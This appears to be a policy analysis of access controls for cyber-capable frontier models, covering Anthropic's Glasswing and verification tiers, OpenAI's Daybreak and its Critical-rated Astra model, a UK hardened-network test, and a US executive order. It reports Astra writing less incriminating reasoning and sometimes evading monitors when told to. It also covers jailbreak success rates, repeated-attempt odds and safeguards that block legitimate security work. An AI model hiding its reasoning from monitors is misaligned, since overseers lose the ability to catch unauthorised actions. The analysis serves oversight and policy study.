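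Most of Anthropic's contribution does not pay for that verification. In August it added $35 million for open-source security to the original $100 million, both as credits for using Claude. Credits can help draft and test patches, and partners use Mythos for this, but credits do not pay volunteers for the hours they spend deciding whether a patch is safe to merge. Cash donations are $4 million, about 3% of the total. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

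### Fable for everyone, Mythos by application

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed to release a model of this class. One week later it announced Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the restricted group. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The system sent Fable 5 users' high-risk requests about cybersecurity or biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that some legitimate security work would be diverted too.

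That explains how the company could release Fable 5 so soon after saying that the safeguards did not exist. It had said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise, and with Fable it gave up much of the precision. A filter that blocks most security work is easier to build than one that distinguishes defenders from attackers. Even so, Anthropic alone decided that Fable's filter was good enough.

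A US export order interrupted access to both models in June. When access returned, Anthropic began to expand access to the restricted model, Mythos 5, starting with indirect use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches but does not let customers ask for an exploit.

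Anthropic widened direct access in October by merging Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The combined programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2, the version released in November. The conditions below come from the current edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
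|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

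An independent researcher needs a paid plan, a description of the work and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The rules for the Defense tier become stricter from 15 December. The Red Team tier adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It keeps users' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and people review what its automated monitors flag. Anthropic keeps no such records for some organisations with an exemption, so there is less to review afterwards.

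Under the same rules, most infrastructure operators belong in the Defense tier, and running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for the Specialized tier. On 30 November Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams in the United States through Amazon's government cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

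Safeguards are now almost the only difference between the public and restricted models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes results from two cybersecurity tests on which Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 after Anthropic switched off Opus's safeguards. Opus scored 67.6% against 61.7% on one test and 81.3% against 78.3% on the other. Mythos 5.2 beats both, but the same model is open to anyone under the name Fable 5.2. Outsiders without permission had no access to this capability in April, but in December they can open an account on a model that has it, and the classifiers have to recognise every dangerous request.

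### Whether a company should choose

Speed is the best argument for letting Anthropic select the defenders. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew it existed, and no legislature or new agency could have chosen and vetted 50 organisations in that time. Anthropic also knew more about the model than anyone else because it had run the tests, and it could see how partners used the model and close an account the same day. It had no neutral option, since releasing the model to everyone or to nobody would also have decided who benefited.

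Early access led to repairs where partners controlled their own code. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws without waiting for a volunteer, and Mosk's results for software makers with early access are consistent with this. The bottleneck at open-source projects is a shortage of reviewers, so it would probably have appeared whoever chose the partners.

The objection is that Anthropic is distributing something everyone depends on. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Repaired open-source code comes close. The wolfSSL fix, for example, is free to anyone who runs the library. Access to Mythos is different, because Anthropic can refuse it. Outsiders therefore benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but the programme doesn't help them repair custom code that only they run. By choosing the partners, Anthropic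 also strongly influenced whose flaws were found first.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in which defenders it chooses. Free credits introduce large customers to a product that they later pay for, and three of the launch partners (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) sell Claude through their clouds. The conflict of interest is greater in the security market, where Anthropic competes with some of its partners. It put Mythos 5 into its own scanner, Claude Security, in August, while its partners' products were still "coming soon". In October it was not yet reviewing applications from companies that wanted to build products on the model. It now accepts applications, but only for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Each restriction has a plausible safety reason, since a product can pass dangerous abilities on to unvetted customers. But outsiders cannot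 tell how much Anthropic was influenced by safety and how much by its commercial interest.

Applicants have little recourse. In the two months after the launch, organisations lobbied Anthropic privately for access, according to Axios. That process favours those with connections. The formal application that replaced it is a clear improvement because it has published criteria and decision times. The October edition of the rules, also titled *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists grounds on which Anthropic may reject an organisation, including the legal environment in which it operates, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These grounds require a company to make judgements about foreign governments and state power. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but the rules mention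 no outside appeal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Anthropic reviews each application to the top tier together with the US government, which gives that tier some public oversight. Glasswing's members moved into the tier without needing new approval for current models, so they have the least restricted access partly because Anthropic picked them early. A newcomer has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and that the Red Team tier does not cover its work.

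Few defenders had access in the first six months. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted only about 200 by then. The Defense tier can in principle give access to many of the others who know how to use the model. It is less helpful to a small utility that has nobody to fill in the form or act on the results.

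The need for speed was a stronger reason for Anthropic to choose the participants itself in April than it is now. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with representatives from industry and government might be the best home for such work in the medium term. Eight months later, Anthropic still decides most applications alone. Handing every decision to a new body could delay urgent cases, but allowing appeals against refusals would not, because an appeal would begin only after Anthropic had refused. Publishing the list of participants would be riskier, because it would show attackers which organisations have the model. Anthropic could instead publish how many applicants it accepts and refuses by sector, size and country, which would let outsiders see whether it favours its own customers.

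## OpenAI: verified users and a public model rated Critical

OpenAI publishes conditions for access and admits defenders who meet them, whereas Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations it had picked. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 to spare security professionals needless refusals. By September, OpenAI had rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale, and released it to paying customers anyway. This made the programme much more important, because OpenAI relied on vetting, along with refusals and monitoring, to keep nearly all of those customers from using the model in the most dangerous ways.

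### How OpenAI verifies users

OpenAI started the programme because two of its safeguards were hindering honest security work. It had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest cybersecurity model at the time, to refuse plainly malicious requests, and it used automated classifiers to monitor for suspicious activity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the problem with a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which a defender or an attacker could send.

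OpenAI's solution was to verify users. Individuals go through an automated identity check, and companies apply for their teams. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. Verified users face fewer safeguards, but they still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI's help page restricts them to systems, accounts, networks and data that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. The permission requirement is hard to enforce because OpenAI cannot tell from a request whether a third party, such as a client, has agreed to the test.

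On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced extra tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. Those in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and do more. For example, it can examine a compiled program for flaws or malicious behaviour without the source code. People who respond to break-ins need this ability because they don't have the source code of the intruders' malware, but it is just as useful to someone hunting for flaws in commercial software.

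| Access in April 2026 | Who could get it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Anyone | General models with the usual refusals and monitoring |
| Trusted access | Verified individuals and approved teams | The same models with fewer interruptions, for security teaching, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research |
| Highest tiers | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | GPT-5.4-Cyber |

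Users of the permissive models may have to give up some privacy. OpenAI warned that it might limit these models for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. It gave the same warning for developers who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know the user, the setting or the purpose. The programme admits thousands of strangers, so OpenAI has to be able to see what they do afterwards.

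OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which followed GPT-5.4-Cyber, and a new general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the summary of Astra's safety documentation in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI reserves a version of the model with fewer cyber refusals for a smaller group of approved Daybreak users, whom it continues to monitor.

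It is hard to tell how many repairs the programme has produced. By April, OpenAI credited Codex Security, its code-scanning product, with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of high or critical severity. Codex Security is a separate product, however, so its results are little evidence of whether verifying users works. The figure is also not comparable with Anthropic's count of patches, because OpenAI counts fixes across the whole software ecosystem, while Anthropic counts only those in open-source projects it scanned itself. OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits for defensive work.

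### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its own rules, called the Preparedness Framework. In Particle News' paraphrase, a model at the High level for cybersecurity could enable working zero-day exploits or assist stealthy intrusions into companies. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough:

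- **Zero-day exploits.** Without human help, the model can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems that people actually use.
- **Whole attacks.** Told only what to achieve, the model can devise a new attack strategy against a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

A hardened system is one whose owner has blocked the usual ways of breaking in. The High and Critical levels differ mainly in how much a person still has to do. A High model can help someone already attacking a company, while a Critical model can do the skilled work alone, so its user has to supply little more than a target.

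On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after recent tests of Astra, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The gap is a reason for caution about the perfect score, as the Italian company's blog says, though the newer flaws may also have been harder.

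Neither score is direct evidence on the first condition, which concerns unknown flaws, because both tests start from known ones. A more relevant result is that Astra also found two zero-days while working on the V8 flaws in the second test, and used them in an exploit. These benchmark results also come from Astra with Daybreak access, not from the public version.

OpenAI's experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a web page file. The attack escaped the sandbox, which is meant to isolate a page from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These attacks are impressive because skilled people have searched this kind of software for flaws for years. The published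 examples fall short of the "many" systems in the definition, so OpenAI seems to have preferred to rate the model too high rather than too low.

An outside evaluation by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, was more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every network attack simulation, up from 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular concluded that offensive use could endanger real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra had also barely improved at evading detection, from 51% to 52%. OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, and in September that left real room for doubt about whether Astra had reached the threshold.

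### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations. Over the following days, OpenAI planned to extend access to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and to developers, including those who use Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

The public version of Astra could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and access was to expand later through Daybreak Blue, an access level for defenders. OpenAI thus released the model but withheld some of its uses, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. In the IAPS proposal's terms, OpenAI applied something like Deny by Default to Astra's most dangerous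 skills and left everything else open.

This works only if the safeguards hold, and OpenAI uses several layers of them. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and to refuse a wider range of them from accounts it considers high-risk. Classifiers check the conversation and signals from inside the model. OpenAI also looks for abuse afterwards and acts against the users responsible. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into dropping its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

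The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.915ⁿ, which passes 50% at the eighth attempt. This reading is pessimistic because OpenAI collected these prompts for their difficulty, similar prompts tend to fail together, and classifiers should catch some of what the model lets through. It is still right to test against persistent attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with simulated attackers that adapt during the conversation, in which a defence counts as successful only if the model withstands every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this stricter test.

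Monitoring, one layer of OpenAI's safeguards, has become weaker with Astra, the model that most needs it. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something unauthorised, such as break into a system nobody asked it to touch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra controls what it writes there better than its predecessor did, and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that these tests were deliberately adversarial and that Astra violates security restrictions less often overall.

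### Why a Critical model went on sale

The Preparedness Framework allows the release of a Critical model but requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, during development and after release. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after an accident while testing other models. By September it judged the safeguards good enough.

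OpenAI also had reasons to want a wide release. Astra is a general-purpose model used mostly for things unrelated to hacking, so withholding the whole model would have deprived every user of it in order to stop a few. The company had also argued in February that many models with strong cyber skills, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available, and that defenders should have such tools first. That is a good argument for Daybreak but a weaker one for a public release, the case for which depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

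OpenAI judged those safeguards itself, and quickly. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level and two days after announcing that Astra had reached it. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, adds that the company "releases it anyway". In April OpenAI had expected versions of its existing safeguards to be sufficient for more powerful future models. The delay in August suggests that Astra's skills exceeded what that plan could handle. To its credit, OpenAI changed its plan after seeing the test results, but it had written the threshold, rated the model and decided that the protections were adequate. A US executive order provides for the government to examine some models before release, and outside testers such as Irregular had measured Astra's skills, but neither the government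 nor the testers decided whether Astra should go on sale.

### The Zero Energy test

In November the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what the Astra models could do with their cyber safeguards switched off. It used Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak route put there for models to find, so any way in had to be one that the designers had missed.

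The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It has separate Windows account systems for the corporate, management and research departments, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the computers.

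Each model started on a machine connected to the network but with no login for the company's systems. AISI told it to gain control of the research department's Windows computers by recovering the password hash of the main administrator account, but gave no advice on how to do this. The hash is a scrambled form of the password, and on Windows an intruder can often log in with the hash alone.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
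|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure that made headlines but is far from typical. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

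Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. The results are weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs used the same one and any mistake in its construction could have helped the model every time.

AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services, including account management servers, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, the models started with a foothold in the network, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could have gained one themselves. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test gaining a foothold and attacking from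 inside the network.

Other conditions made the task easier. Automated protection was running, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways to break in.

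The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these limits. An attack that takes 15 hours gives a security team plenty of time to notice it, and Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra was mediocre at staying hidden. But many organisations have nobody watching at night, so a test without defenders is realistic for a small waterworks.

Within those limits, the result is a real advance. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and Windows internals, rather than just running through known techniques. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. It closely matches the second condition for Critical, a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal, and AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating. This removes much of the doubt that Irregular's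 evaluation had left.

The advance was also fast. The simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and both Astra models beat it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The NCSC responded by warning that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

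None of this shows how safe people are from an attacker who uses ChatGPT. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and states in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk requests and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. The test did not measure how well those safeguards work, which would require running the same attack through the public product and repeatedly trying to get past its refusals. The results are a closer guide to what approved users could do with the more permissive version, although OpenAI monitors them too. Who gets approved matters more as the underlying model becomes more capable.

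### Checking many people or choosing a few

OpenAI favors verification partly because, as it wrote in April, it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and automated checks that would replace individual decisions over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and contrasts it with Anthropic's approach. Verification also scales better, because software can check thousands of identities in the time a committee needs to assess a few companies, and it lets applicants without connections fill in a form instead of lobbying.

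The two companies' approaches differed most that April and have grown closer as models became more dangerous. OpenAI moved towards selecting users for its top tier, and at launch it limited Astra's strongest skills to a small test group. Anthropic moved towards verification for its lowest tier, which now accepts individuals who show a photo ID. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much a person with ordinary credentials should be able to do.

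Objective criteria can still shut people out. OpenAI checks identity for basic access, but it asks applicants for the higher tiers to show that they are defenders and to give details of their professional use (OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*). A student who looks for flaws in the evenings can pass the identity check but has little evidence to offer for the higher tiers. OpenAI says it wants to reach legitimate defenders "large and small", and the first participants it announced included open-source security teams and vulnerability researchers as well as large companies (OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026)). Its free security scanning has also reached more than 1,000 open-source projects, which helps maintainers who want to find flaws in their own projects but not researchers who want to investigate other people's software.

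Credentials don't solve every problem for professionals either. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) complained in August that restrictions on frontier models hamper security teams while they are responding to an attack, and that their adversaries have no such constraints. Bianco writes for Talos, the threat research group of Cisco, which was among Anthropic's first Glasswing partners, so the complaint doesn't come only from people who were denied access. OpenAI concedes much of this. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A company that has automated its response to break-ins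 would probably use that interface, so it could lose the AI's help during a break-in.

Both approaches reduce users' privacy, but verification affects more people. Users give OpenAI proof of identity, and those who want permissive models may also have to let it keep what they type. A security consultant's contract with a client may not allow that, so the consultant has to use a weaker model or, more likely, an open-weight one that keeps no records. OpenAI argues that the risk depends on the user and the use as well as the model, so stronger tools require better visibility. That is reasonable, but it makes OpenAI's records a valuable target for thieves.

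Fraud is the most obvious weakness of admitting thousands of people. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a criminal who gets past the checks. A programme with 50 members would then have about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and one with 5,000 members would have a 99% chance. This somewhat overstates the advantage of selection, because Glasswing's members are organisations. If each of 50 organisations gave the model to 100 employees, Glasswing would also have 5,000 users. Selection does add an employer who hired those people, supervises them and has a lot to lose if one of them misuses the model.

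Criminals can also take over an honest user's account or buy access from someone else. The NCSC said in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and that the attackers' sources of AI included illegal resellers of model access and cheap open models (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC was not describing stolen Daybreak accounts, and it said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. But a market for illicit access already exists, and a verified account with fewer refusals would be worth more there than an ordinary one.

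OpenAI does not expect its identity requirements to stop all misuse and relies on its other safeguards as well. Once a thief has logged in with a verified user's account, only monitoring can catch the misuse, and it works best when the thief's requests look different from the owner's. In the permissive tiers the two may look alike, because an authorised break-in test can involve the same requests a criminal would send.

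## Executive Order 14409: the government's early look at new models

OpenAI judged for itself that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough for public release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the US government a part in such decisions. Under Section 3, the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency, sets a secret threshold for hacking ability. A developer whose model passes it may show the model to the government up to 30 days before other organisations get it, and may choose those organisations together with officials. The developer does not need a licence to release the model. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them, so most of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

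### What Section 3 sets up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. They first had to develop a classified process for testing what a model can do in a cyberattack, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers and researchers learn the test results only "as appropriate".

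The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Department of War. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director decides only where the threshold lies or also whether each model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the director does both, and objects that one official then sets and applies the standard with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA has the expertise because it breaks into foreign networks itself, but that work also gives it its own interest in what the models can do.

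A developer can then choose to ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though press reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum gap between the partner release and the public one.

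A draft from May had allowed 90 days. A month is probably enough to run existing tests but too short to build a new one as demanding as the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network. The lost time matters more if officials also want to use the model to repair government systems. If every unpatched machine had the same chance of being patched each day, and patching took 90 days on average, 72% of machines would still be exposed to a flaw 30 days after its discovery and 37% after 90 days.

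The developer and the government then select the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. This is differential access with officials helping to choose, much as the IAPS researchers had recommended. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for settling disagreements. Other parts of the order provide for a vulnerability clearinghouse and help for small operators.

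Section 3(c) bars reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. For weeks, people in Washington had been discussing an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the clause rejects that idea, while the rest of the section creates the government test such an agency would need to determine when a model has become dangerous.

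Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Executive orders routinely include this language. A company could not sue merely because officials had ignored the 30-day limit, though it could still sue under other laws.

### The framework completed in August

The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with a larger group. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those at the meeting agreed to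 the arrangement.

The fullest account of the contents is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relies on several people briefed on the meetings. They described a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and said the last two terms were not clearly defined. Under the order, by contrast, the test concerns only cyber capabilities, and open models are not exempt. The classified threshold may be more precise, but only some people are allowed to see it.

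Leaving out open-weight models is a serious limitation. An early look could be most useful for these models because nobody can recall them after release. As Nolan points out, the exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The government would have been unlikely to see those early under a voluntary American scheme, but the scheme could have covered American open-weight developers, some of whom are unsure whether they may submit a model.

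Axios also reports that, during the review, the models would be in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If so, the rule would restrict companies' internal use of their unreleased models, which many governance proposals have overlooked. But the word could also mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk.

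A mixed group of administration officials would carry out the review, and they want to test models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model is more informative than testing an early version, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems before a launch date that is already set.

The government had not published the threshold, the list of trusted partners or any route of appeal. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a partner. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking officials how far the industry had influenced the framework. It was still secret a week later, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknowns which models it covers and who has access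 to it.

While agencies were implementing the order, officials told the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

### Which releases the government has reviewed

The best-documented case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, 12 days after the planned launch. This chronology comes from the Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner.

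Accounts differ on who chose the partners. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would mean officials could reject partners as well as be told who they were. Section 3 refers only to collaboration, which could mean either.

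The clearest sign of a review in the months after August concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman, the company's president, referred to the voluntary US review when the model came out. A full 30-day review ending that day would have had to start on 4 August, the day of the White House briefing. Officials therefore either had less than the maximum time or began before they had presented the finished rules to the industry. Brockman's remark does not establish what they tested or whether Astra formally counted as a covered frontier model.

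### One model, from first contact to release

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model that is good at writing exploits. It plans to give the model to 40 outside organisations on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, and it takes part in the voluntary review. The right-hand column shows what the order and the press accounts of the framework do not specify.

| Date | What happens | What the public text leaves open |
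|---|---|---|
| Early January | The company asks whether its model is covered | Which office answers, how soon, and what the company must hand over |
| Mid-January | The NSA applies the classified tests | Whether the safeguards are on, whether the company sees the score, and how it can contest the result |
| 30 January | The government's access begins | Whose computers run the model, what agencies may use it for, and whether the clock restarts if the company changes it |
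| February | The company and officials choose the 40 partners | The criteria, and who prevails in a disagreement |
| Late February | Testers find a serious danger | Whether they can ask for a delay or stronger safeguards, and what follows a refusal |
| 1 March | The partners get the model | How long they have it before the public, and whether the government keeps its access |
| 1 April | The public gets the model | Whether the next version needs a new review |

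The late-February gap is the most important. Section 3 gives officials no power to postpone the launch, so the company could hear their findings and still release the model on 1 March. But it would also know that the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Claude models ten days after Trump signed the order, and would have difficulty treating a request from the same government as mere advice.

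A dispute over partners could be just as awkward. Section 3 does not compel the company to remove a foreign bank from its list if officials object, or to add a defence contractor they prefer. The company might still do both to avoid delay, and outsiders would not know that the list had changed.

The scheme's workload could depend on whether officials review updates as well as new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two to three months after GPT-6 Astra. A 30-day review of every update would take up at least a third of the time between releases. If officials reviewed only the first version, a later one could gain dangerous abilities without officials getting an early look at it.

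The company could also avoid this whole process by never asking for it. The order contains no penalty for that, and it does not provide for the NSA to designate a model whose developer does not take part. A developer that publishes its model's weights would apparently be outside the framework from the start.

### Whether the rules should be secret

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on the answers, or train it to fail and so avoid the designation. If the government published a precise threshold, foreign intelligence services would also learn which abilities the United States considers most dangerous and how far its models have advanced. Publishing the list of trusted partners carries the same risk as publishing Glasswing's membership.

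None of these reasons applies as strongly to the procedure. A deadline for the NSA's answer or a way to appeal would be of little use to an attacker. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios raised this, a White House official replied that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was defending the government's discretion and did not identify any harm from publication. The government could describe even the threshold in general terms, as OpenAI has done with its Critical level, while keeping the tests secret.

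Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that wants enforceable AI rules, as objecting that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Nolan also quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews where people can see and question them. Trahan is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would set up civilian-led federal oversight.

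The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes how officials could abuse a secret selection process. Before an election, an administration could make its own party's national committee a trusted partner and exclude the other party's. It could also hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and there is no evidence that anything like them has happened. They are meant to show that outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

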